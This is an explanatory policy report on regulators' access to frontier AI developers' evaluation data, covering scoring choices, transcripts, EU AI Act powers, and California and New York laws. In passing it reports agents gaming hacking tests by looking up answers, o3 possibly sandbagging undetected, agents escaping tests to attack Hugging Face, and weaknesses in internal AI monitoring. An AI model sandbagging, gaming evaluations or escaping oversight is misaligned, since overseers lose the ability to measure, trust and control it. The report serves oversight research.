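# Regulators' access to AI developers' evaluation data, for checking or pricing capabilities

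## What does the developer know that the regulator does not?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They test what a new model can do before release, and often during training. Some tests cover ordinary work like programming, and others cover abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The developer usually picks the tests, runs them on its own computers and keeps the results. Several governments require developers by law to assess these dangers, but the officials who apply the laws mostly see what the company passes on. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes an "inherent information deficit between industry and government" and contrasts AI with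 aviation, where regulators may carry out sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology.

Evaluation data means everything an evaluation produces: the scores, the test set-up, the transcripts and logs, and the record of which model version was tested. A published result usually consists of the scores and a partial description of the rest.

### One test and what it leaves behind

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into computer systems. It prepares 40 tasks, each a small simulated network containing a secret file, and lets the model try each task 10 times. An attempt succeeds if the model returns the file's contents. Of the 400 attempts, 40 succeed.

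Suppose a developer runs a model ten times on each of 40 tasks, and 40 of the 400 attempts succeed. The headline score could be 10%, the share of attempts that succeeded, but the developer could also count the tasks that the model solved at least once. If the model has a 10% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it fails all ten attempts at a task with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35. It therefore solves about 65% of the tasks at least once, or 26 of the 40. The developer could truthfully report either 10% or 65% from the same 400 attempts.

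Researchers call the general measure pass@k. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) defines it as the average over all tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success in one attempt and k is the number of attempts. The appropriate k depends on the claim. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of model training, treats the single-attempt score as a measure of reliability and the k-attempt score as a measure of what the model can reach, and warns against switching between them without saying so. Reliability matters to a customer with a coding assistant, while reach matters to an intruder who can try again after every failure. Training can raise the single-attempt score while lowering the k-attempt score, because a model that relies more on its usual approach may no longer solve tasks it used to solve occasionally.

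An average also hides how the successes spread over the tasks. Here are two imagined models with the same 40 successes:

| | Single-attempt score | Solved at least once in ten | Solved ten times out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: a 10% chance on every task | 10% | about 65% | practically none |
| Model B: always solves 4 tasks, never the other 36 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A regulator who also had the number of successes on each of the 40 tasks could tell these models apart and calculate the score for any k up to ten. The standard formula, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces to Chen and colleagues' paper on OpenAI's Codex, estimates the chance of at least one success in k attempts at a task. If the model succeeded c times in n attempts, the estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. For a task with one success in ten, the estimate for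 five attempts is 1 − 126/252, or 50%. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, so it fails if the developer let the model carry notes from one attempt to the next. The regulator could not tell from the scores whether this had happened.

For that, the regulator needs to know the set-up: the prompts, the tools, the time and computing budget, the harness (the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions), and whether the developer had switched off the model's safeguards. A model with its safeguards on may refuse a hacking task that it could have done, and the refusal then counts as a failure. A small budget can also lower a model's score. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, normally caps a set of its hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task. According to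 AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the cap keeps results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. The institute allows up to 100 million tokens on its larger simulated networks and expects that even more would help.

Even a test's answer format can change what its results seem to show. OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a test of practical virology in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires the model to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes the case and suggests that the easier format may have hit its ceiling. OpenAI had named the format it used, and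 SecureBio published its recommended one only afterwards, so this was hardly concealment. But a regulator with only OpenAI's scores would have missed the improvement from o1 to o3.

The developer also has the 400 transcripts. A full transcript contains the instructions given to the model, its reasoning, every command it gave, the computer's replies, the final answer and the grader's decision. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which only such transcripts explained a score. Some agents passed hacking challenges by finding the answers in online blogs. Others failed because a tool was missing, or because the grader marked a correct answer wrong. The paper also reports faults in 25 of the 50 tasks in an airline customer-service test. When the faulty tasks were dropped, the share of tasks that an agent solved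 in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 agents. In the imagined test, some of the 40 successes might likewise be looked-up answers, and some of the 360 failures might be refusals or crashes.

Transcripts are useful only to someone who can get through them. At UK AISI's lower cap, 400 attempts could use up to a billion tokens, so a reader would need AI tools to search them, and those tools make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues concede this but argue that closely reading a small set of logs still yields more than spending the same money on extra runs. That seems right for a regulator, which usually wants to know whether to believe a number it already has.

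Finally, the developer has the model itself, in the exact version that took the test. Developers go on training a model under the same name, and a checkpoint (a saved version) from one month may differ from the next month's. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, of April 2026, records that this Anthropic model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The following month, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint had completed it in 6 of 10. With ten attempts each, luck could account for that gap. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated network attack that the earlier one had failed, and the institute concluded that later versions of a model can meaningfully change its estimates. A score reported without the exact version may therefore describe a model that is no longer in use.

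An outsider can recalculate the score from transcripts, and with access to the model can rerun the test or run a different one that the developer never thought of or never wanted to run.

### How the evidence reaches the state

The least demanding route is publication. Most frontier developers issue a model report or system card with each major model, and the regulator reads what everyone else reads. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, think policy should often favour this route, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice harm and governments are short of staff. But public test questions can end up in the training data of later models, and details of a bioweapons test could help someone planning an attack. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for such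 tests, advise developers to leave out sensitive details and show them to an independent body, which then vouches for them in the report. Their checklist includes the exact model version, the active safeguards, the number of runs and the elicitation, meaning the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Reed and colleagues checked three relatively detailed reports from spring 2025 against this list and found that none gave full details of elicitation or included an example question.

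A filing duty requires a developer to send specified information to an authority without waiting for a request, so officials get something even when they don't know what to ask for. The drawback is that the legislature has to decide in advance what must be filed. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large developers to file confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the underlying evaluation data stay with the company.

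A regulator can learn more by making a specific demand, such as for the transcripts of a named test or for the model itself. The EU's AI Act includes powers to request further documentation. In the United States, a Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on request. How useful this power is depends on how much the regulator knows about what material exists.

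The developer can also give an outside evaluator access, as Anthropic did with UK AISI. Such access can reveal things that no filing would contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) mentions a researcher from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. But according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside assessments still rely on public information, deeper access comes through individually negotiated contracts, and developers can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluator publishes. The closest access to a model can therefore also be the access that the developer controls most, unless a law gives the regulator its own right to test.

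### What the state wants it for

How much of this information a regulator needs depends on its purpose. Checking a claim takes the least precision, because the regulator only needs a yes or no answer. If a developer states that its model cannot break into a certain kind of system, one authentic transcript of a success refutes the statement, whether the model succeeds 10% or 65% of the time. Confirming the statement is harder, since 400 failures may only mean that the testers did a poor job of eliciting the capability.

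Suppose that a law required an outside audit of any model that solves half of the 40 tasks. The imagined model is far below that threshold by its single-attempt score and well above it by its ten-attempt score, so the law would have to set the number of attempts, the budget, the harness and the state of the safeguards, and keep them the same for every developer. Current laws mostly avoid this problem by basing their thresholds on training compute or revenue. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools", and errors matter only in cases near the threshold.

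With a capability charge, a tax or fee whose amount depends on what the model can do, measurement errors matter at every score, not only near a threshold. If the developer repeated the imagined test on the same model and the same tasks, chance alone would spread the single-attempt score between roughly 7% and 13% in 95 repeats out of 100, even with no dispute over the set-up. That spread would not affect a rule with a threshold at 30%. But if the fee were proportional to the score, a developer at the top of the range would pay almost double what a developer at the bottom paid for an identical model.

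Charging for capabilities also requires a scale that can still measure the most capable models. UK AISI estimates time horizons, which are the lengths of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that models complete at a stated success rate. AISI found that without the token cap, recent models succeeded so often on its set of hacking tasks that it could not calculate a horizon. That result is enough for a regulator to tell that a model exceeds a threshold, but not to set a charge that depends on how far the model exceeds it.

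### Models that stay inside the company

The gap between what the developer and the regulator know is widest for internal deployment, when a company uses a model itself before or without releasing it publicly. Once a model is on the market, customers complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors measure it against their own. A regulator can compare all of this with what the developer filed. Kwon and Casper argue that a purely internal model generates none of these signals. This slightly overstates the gap, because a regulator may still learn about the model from whistleblowers, mandatory reports of some incidents, or company disclosures, such as the test results Anthropic disclosed for Mythos Preview before releasing it. But these sources depend on an employee willing to speak out, something having gone wrong, or the company itself.

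The internal model may also be more capable than the public one. Developers often run "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request, and may give them access to private code or let them launch training runs. This is one reason to treat the public version as a poor guide to the internal one, even when the two share a name. Charnock and colleagues therefore count a model as internally deployed whenever it does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research, whether or not customers can use it too.

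Demands for information work badly here because of a problem that Kwon and Casper describe as circular. A regulator must establish that a model falls under the law before it can use its powers, but it would need those powers to obtain the relevant facts: how much computing power went into training, what the model can do, and what the company uses it for. New York's law partly solves this by requiring large developers to register, but the register doesn't list the models they run internally.

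Test results also go out of date faster for internal models. Customers expect a public model to behave the same from one week to the next, but staff can fine-tune an internal model daily, connect it to new tools and split it into variants. Kwon and Casper describe a system that the company assesses in January and modifies throughout February. By March its abilities may have changed substantially, without any single change large enough to trigger a disclosure under criteria that the company wrote itself. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report benchmark scores for internal models at every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner, along with how long the models work without human steering and how much of the computing power for running models goes to internal ones. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice, which spells out how developers can comply with the AI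 Act, specifies which of these facts a developer has to disclose.

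## What can the European Commission compel a developer to hand over?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand documents about an AI model, test the model and fine a developer that refuses. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build products on. Developers have had to follow the rules for these models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026.

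In its guidance on the August change, the European Commission describes informal talks with developers as "a first tool of choice" and keeps formal demands for cases where talking is not sufficient. A developer in such talks knows that a formal demand could follow, so the law influences even its voluntary answers.

### What developers must already keep on file

Article 53 requires every provider (the Act's word for a company that develops a model and places it on the market) to keep technical documentation up to date. It must include a description of the training and testing process and the results of the model's evaluation. The provider must give this documentation to the AI Office on request.

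Annex XI of the AI Act sets the minimum contents of a developer's technical documentation. It requires more for models "with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must describe their evaluation methods, criteria, metrics and results in detail, along with any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Article 55 also requires them to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

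For the imagined hacking test with 40 successes in 400 attempts, the annex would cover the score, the metric and the method, but it does not mention transcripts. A developer could file an honest description of the test and keep all 400 transcripts on its own servers.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) was drafted by independent experts and is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Most of the relevant companies have signed. Under the safety and security chapter, a signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the time it places the model on the EU market. The report must contain all evaluation results that bear on systemic risk and explain how the developer ran the tests, scored them and elicited the model's abilities. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and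 outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks for them. For the public, signatories publish summarised versions of their Model Reports as necessary, according to a list of the commitments on LexBlog.

Five samples give the AI Office only limited evidence. If the developer drew five transcripts at random from the 400, there is a 59% chance that none of them would show a successful attempt. The AI Office then could not tell whether the model had really broken into anything or had looked up the answer, and it would have to ask for more transcripts.

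The developer also decides much of what its evaluation scores mean. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that the Code names the stages at which developers owe disclosure but lets them define what is relevant. One of her examples is OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which discloses that OpenAI counted refusals of dangerous requests in capability tests as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. This is a cautious choice, but if another developer counts refusals as failures, the AI Office can't compare the two companies' scores without the underlying records.

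### Asking for more

Article 91 allows the Commission to request the documentation that developers must already keep. It can also request "additional information" needed to judge whether a developer complies with the Act. That could include all 400 transcripts, if officials can explain why they need them. One good reason would be that the Act requires a proper evaluation, and officials cannot tell from a score whether half the attempts crashed.

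A request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer is responsible for the answers even if its lawyers write them. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer beforehand. The Commission can also send a request when the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, asks for one and shows that it needs the information for its own tasks.

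To make a specific demand, officials have to know what to ask for. They might sensibly start by requesting an inventory of every dangerous-capability test on a model, with dates and model versions, and then choose which transcripts they want. But they would have no independent way to check that the inventory was complete. If a developer left out an embarrassing test, the AI Office would probably find out only from an employee, an outside researcher or its own testing.

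### Testing the model itself

Article 92 gives the AI Office the power to run that testing after consulting the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Office may evaluate a model to check the provider's compliance if the answers under Article 91 are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk at EU level, "in particular" after a formal alert from the scientific panel. Because the article joins these grounds with "or", the Office can investigate systemic risk without waiting for an information request to fail. The phrase "in particular" suggests that it doesn't need an alert either.

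The Act itself is vague about what access means. It mentions APIs (the interfaces through which software sends requests to a model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer could have argued for months about whether this covered the model's weights. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026 and which took effect on 10 August, settles much of this. Depending on the aim of the evaluation, the Commission may require access to:

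- the model through an API, or from inside the company
- the source code and the weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the state of the system during a conversation, with the ability to inspect and change it
- anything that the developer's own employees can reach.

The developer may not impose technical or other limits that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. The Commission can also specify minimum speed and capacity, because a developer could otherwise comply with an access order but provide a connection too slow for thousands of long test runs. It can require the developer to switch off logging of the Commission's use of the model, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. With those logs, the developer could read the test questions and train the model on them before the next round.

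Independent experts may do the testing on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can pick them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. In judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with a model provider over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically rule an expert out. Experts must declare their interests, and developers may object to an appointment if they give reasons.

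The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, commented on the draft in April 2026. Its head of European policy, Risto Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, supported the access and logging rules. He pointed to METR's test of OpenAI's o3 model, which METR itself had described as "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning that o3 could have underperformed on purpose without METR noticing. Uuk also made seven requests, and the Commission took up only parts of them:

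| What Uuk asked for | What the final regulation contains |
|---|---|
| Stricter independence: no current ties to any model provider, exclusion for recent ties from August 2028, public declarations, a 12-month wait before taking an industry job, removal of compromised experts | Declarations of interest and a power to end appointments, but no automatic exclusion and no waiting period |
| Emergency orders that clearly cover models already on the market, and that remain possible during proceedings | Emergency orders before proceedings open, with no explicit mention of models already on the market |
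| Confidentiality for companies that complain about a provider | General protection of confidential information, with no rule on complainants' identities |
| Grounds and ceilings for periodic penalties, which grow until a company complies | A mention of such penalties, with neither grounds nor ceilings |
| Published summaries of findings, and a way for outsiders to submit evidence | Neither |
| Evaluation periods that fit the model's complexity and risk | No rule on length |
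| Access to versions with and without safeguards | No explicit rule |

The last gap may matter less than it seems, because the rule on employee-level access should cover a version without safeguards if the developer's staff use one. The lack of a rule on publication is harder to fill with other existing rules. The Commission could complete an evaluation, find that a developer's claims were wrong and never tell anyone outside the proceedings.

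### Fines and emergency orders

Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher for any provider with turnover above €500 million, so the maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in turnover is €600 million.

A developer risks this fine if it breaks the Act's rules for models, fails to answer an information request, gives incorrect or misleading answers, denies access for an evaluation, or ignores a Commission demand for corrective measures under Article 93. The Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, but it doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous, so it can fine a developer just for withholding the 400 transcripts.

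Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, not counting evidence. The draft rules had set a minimum of 14 days, as Digital Watch reported in *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The Court of Justice of the European Union can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A developer can't easily avoid a fine by delaying, because the Commission has five years to impose one and every formal request restarts that period, up to a total of ten years plus any time spent in court.

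In urgent cases, the Implementing Regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The Commission needs a prima facie finding of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. This power may be open to challenge, because Articles 91, 92 and 101 don't mention interim measures and a developer could argue that a regulation meant to arrange procedures can't create them.

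None of these powers lets officials take a model's weights by force. If a developer pays the fine and still refuses, the Commission's strongest remaining step is to demand that it withdraw the model from the EU. Withdrawal would be a serious loss for most developers, but it would also cut off European customers, so the Commission would presumably hesitate to demand it over a set of test logs.

### The months of talks over Mythos

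The longest public dispute over access to a model began before the Commission could compel developers to hand anything over. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited it to selected partners. UK AISI was able to test it, but the EU was not. By May the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic without obtaining access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had meanwhile offered the Commission GPT-5.5 Cyber. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had formally requested Mythos, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, did not answer directly.

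Anthropic made an offer to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, on 31 May. Pulcini reported in *Cybersicurezza* that the terms were still open in June. One question was what access Anthropic might gain to EU computer systems through Mythos, according to *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“* on the Lithuanian news site klaipeda.diena.lt. The US government then complicated the talks by limiting foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models, but later eased the restrictions.

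On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, the successor to the April preview. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) adds that the access agreement left out the newest version, Mythos 5.1. According to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

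The Commission had no enforceable right to the model for most of these five months, so they should not be read as resistance to a legal demand. From August it did have one, at least on paper, but it still settled for a negotiated arrangement with a different agency. It may have judged that talks already close to success would be faster than a formal order. Anthropic might also have disputed whether a model released only to chosen partners was on the EU market. Because the Commission obtained the access by agreement, we can infer little from ENISA's testing about how a developer would respond to an order under Article 92.

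### The first formal requests

In late August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal information requests, which a legal commentary on Mondaq divides into two groups. The first group went to developers of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The second group covered copyright and transparency, and went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of the informal talks.

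Press reports often don't distinguish copyright requests from safety requests. In October, for example, AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* described requests to more than 30 companies about copyright and security risks. A reader would conclude that the Commission was questioning all of them about safety. The Commission did not publish which companies received the safety requests, but the group is probably much smaller, since only a handful of companies train the most advanced models.

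On Friday 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from tests. In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the new questions to journalists in Lisbon, ECO reported in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. The companies had answered the earlier requests, and the AI Office was still analysing the replies. But the Commission lacked an overall picture of how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe, and it had learned of some from the press.

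Officials had sounded more satisfied in the summer. On 31 July they told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission of incidents before making them public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Both accounts can be true. The companies reported the incidents they were about to announce, and Virkkunen confirmed in November that they had filed reports, but the Commission did not have a full count. Her explanation was that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. An information request cannot produce records of an escape that the developer never recorded.

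The Commission asked for more than counts in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report on the questions by the news outlet Rapporteur. A Commission spokesperson told Rapporteur that officials also wanted to know how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. They also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Answering that last question would probably involve internal test results, so it is a real test of the Commission's powers under Article 91.

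There is no public sign that the Commission has opened an evaluation under Article 92. In Lisbon, Virkkunen spoke of investigations only as a possible next step. In the same newsletter, dated 24 November, Uuk describes an open letter from several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They urged the EU to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, the removal of models from the market. They would have had less reason to ask for this if they knew of an evaluation already under way. This evidence is indirect, and the Commission could have started an evaluation quietly because it has no duty to announce one. The signatories also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and evaluation results, because the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations.

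### Can officials inspect a developer's premises?

For a model as such, the Commission can compel a developer to provide documents and technical access under Articles 91 and 92. It cannot enter the developer's buildings, because neither article includes that right.

The Commission can carry out on-site inspections for some products built on models. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, as CADE reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. These include a developer's own chatbot. The AI Office also oversees AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. For all of these systems, the new Article 75a lets officials enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy records in any medium, question staff and seal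 rooms. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary.

An inspection of a chatbot might lawfully turn up test logs that matter for the model beneath it, because Article 75a restricts the use of the information to "the purpose of this Regulation", which includes the rules for models. But the AI Office would need a genuine reason to inspect the chatbot, and the premises must be in the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so officials in a European sales office might find few people who know how the developer ran a particular test.

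Article 75a also lets the AI Office order a company to retain data. Articles 91 and 92 contain no equivalent power for models. The omission is awkward because developers produce enormous numbers of transcripts and have ordinary reasons to delete them, such as cost and privacy. The Commission can fine a developer for an incomplete answer, but it may struggle to show negligence if the developer had already deleted the transcripts in good faith.

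Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers, according to Martino Lena. That would largely solve the problem of knowing what to ask for. Articles 91 and 92 do not provide for permanent teams, so for now the developers would probably have to agree to them.

### Models that are not on the EU market

Article 2 of the Act, reproduced as amended in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. The definition of a provider has the same limit. However, a developer must notify the Commission before release, once it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. The AI Office can therefore learn that such a model exists, but has no clear right to its test results at that stage.

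This became a practical problem with the escaped agents, because the incidents happened during tests. Some legal experts think that the Act does not cover a model at that stage, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official gave the site a broader reading. The Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but if a model escaped from the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case, the Act would apply. The site expects that this interpretation could lead to the first legal fights with the companies. (Its headline speaks of an investigation, but the article describes information requests.)

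Even if the courts accepted the official's reading, it would help the Commission only after something had gone wrong. Suppose a developer in California uses a new, unreleased model for its own research for six months, and the model does not escape. An explanatory passage in the Act's preamble exempts models used purely internally, as long as that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. The Commission would then have little basis for demanding the test results, however capable the model was.

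If the company later releases the model in the EU, Article 53 requires it to document its testing process, and officials can ask about the months before release. By then, the version used in the early tests may no longer exist. The AI Office's rights are therefore strongest after release, when outsiders can already examine the model.

### Could the Commission collect data in order to set a charge?

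The Commission probably cannot use the present AI Act to compel a developer to hand over evaluation data for calculating a capability charge. Article 91 lets it request additional information only if it needs the information to assess compliance with the Act, and the Act contains no such charge to comply with. Article 92 allows testing to assess compliance or systemic risk, not to calculate what a company owes.

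The Commission may have a way around this for documents that developers already keep. As Article 91 is worded, the compliance condition applies to "additional information" and not to the documentation under Articles 53 and 55, which includes evaluation results. The Commission might therefore be able to request that documentation without showing that it is necessary for a compliance check. But every request must state its legal basis and purpose. The Act does not include calculating a charge as a purpose, so a developer would have a good argument for refusing a request made for that reason.

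It is less clear whether the Commission may reuse data it gathered for a proper reason. Suppose officials obtain a model's hacking scores to check its risk assessment, and the EU later introduces a charge based on such scores. Article 75a expressly limits the use of information obtained under it to the purposes of the Act. Article 91 has no such express limit, but the requirement to state a purpose would mean little if the Commission could use the answer for anything. The safest course would be for the law that creates the charge to give the authorities their own right to the data, or to state plainly that they may reuse what the AI Office holds.

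Regulators would probably need a new right to information to set a charge based on AI capabilities. Such a charge requires the same measurements from every developer, at regular intervals and under the same conditions. The AI Office makes formal demands case by case, so it might have 400 transcripts from one developer, five from another and none from a third because talks had gone smoothly and no demand was needed.

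The payments the Act already allows are not based on a model's capabilities. The amount of a fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of an infringement. Under Article 75a, the AI Office can also recover the cost of supervising an AI system that broke the rules, including staff and technical resources. A developer that follows every rule would owe nothing under either provision, even if its model were very capable.

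## What must developers hand over in the United States and elsewhere?

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, so American developers' duties come mainly from the states. California enacted its law in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed that level today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. According to the same commentary, the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in these states, which in practice means every major developer in the world.

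### California's summaries

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

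Developers whose revenue, counting affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also use their reports to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They must publish a framework describing how they look for dangerous capabilities and what they do when they find one. Each developer writes its own framework, but the law then requires the developer to follow it.

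SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A test of whether a model can hack by itself is clearly relevant to this definition, but a test of how much it helps a human hacker may not be, because the human is in charge of the attack.

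Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The default is every three months, but a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing. The developer also has a lot of control over the assessments themselves, since its own framework sets out how it assesses these risks.

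SB 53 says little about what the office should do with the summaries. The office must let only staff who need to know the contents see them, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. The office must also review reports of safety incidents and may pass those reports to the Legislature, the governor and other agencies, but the law does not require it to review the summaries and does not mention sharing them.

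Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts only if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke deception. As far as is publicly known, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 injured nobody, so it is unclear whether SB 53 required a report of the attack.

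Only the state attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, although smaller ones have some of the same duties. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, while a fine under the EU's AI Act could reach 3%. An attorney general could seek more for multiple violations, but would have to prove each one.

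SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This part of the law comes closest to checking a claimed capability. If a developer announced that its model could not run a cyberattack alone, but its own logs showed successful attacks, the attorney general would have a case. The rule probably would not cover an exaggerated score on an ordinary programming test.

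### New York's power to ask for more

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter. It would have let the attorney general see a developer's safety protocol without the redactions in the public version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law cut these to $1 million and $3 million, IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports.

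The original bill would also have required developers to keep records of their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, which would have mattered more to anyone checking the results. The final law drops this requirement, so a developer can delete its transcripts after writing its summary.

The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of SB 53. Its wording on frameworks differs, so Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* slightly overstates the similarity when it concludes that the two laws require identical frameworks and reports. California asks a developer to describe how it "approaches" a list of topics, while New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, therefore expect New York's frameworks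 to be more detailed.

New York also gives its regulator a larger role. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the summaries on internal use, and developers need its agreement to file less often than every three months. The office may share the summaries with other public bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general.

The most important difference is that the office can expand the filing duty. Section 1429 lets it adopt rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. A rule could, for example, make developers state the number of attempts, the harness and the elicitation method for every test they summarise. It is less clear that a rule could require all the transcripts, because a developer could argue that a reporting requirement doesn't cover raw records. The office could also use a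 rule to restore some of the record-keeping that the legislature dropped, though it would have to explain why lawmakers had left it out.

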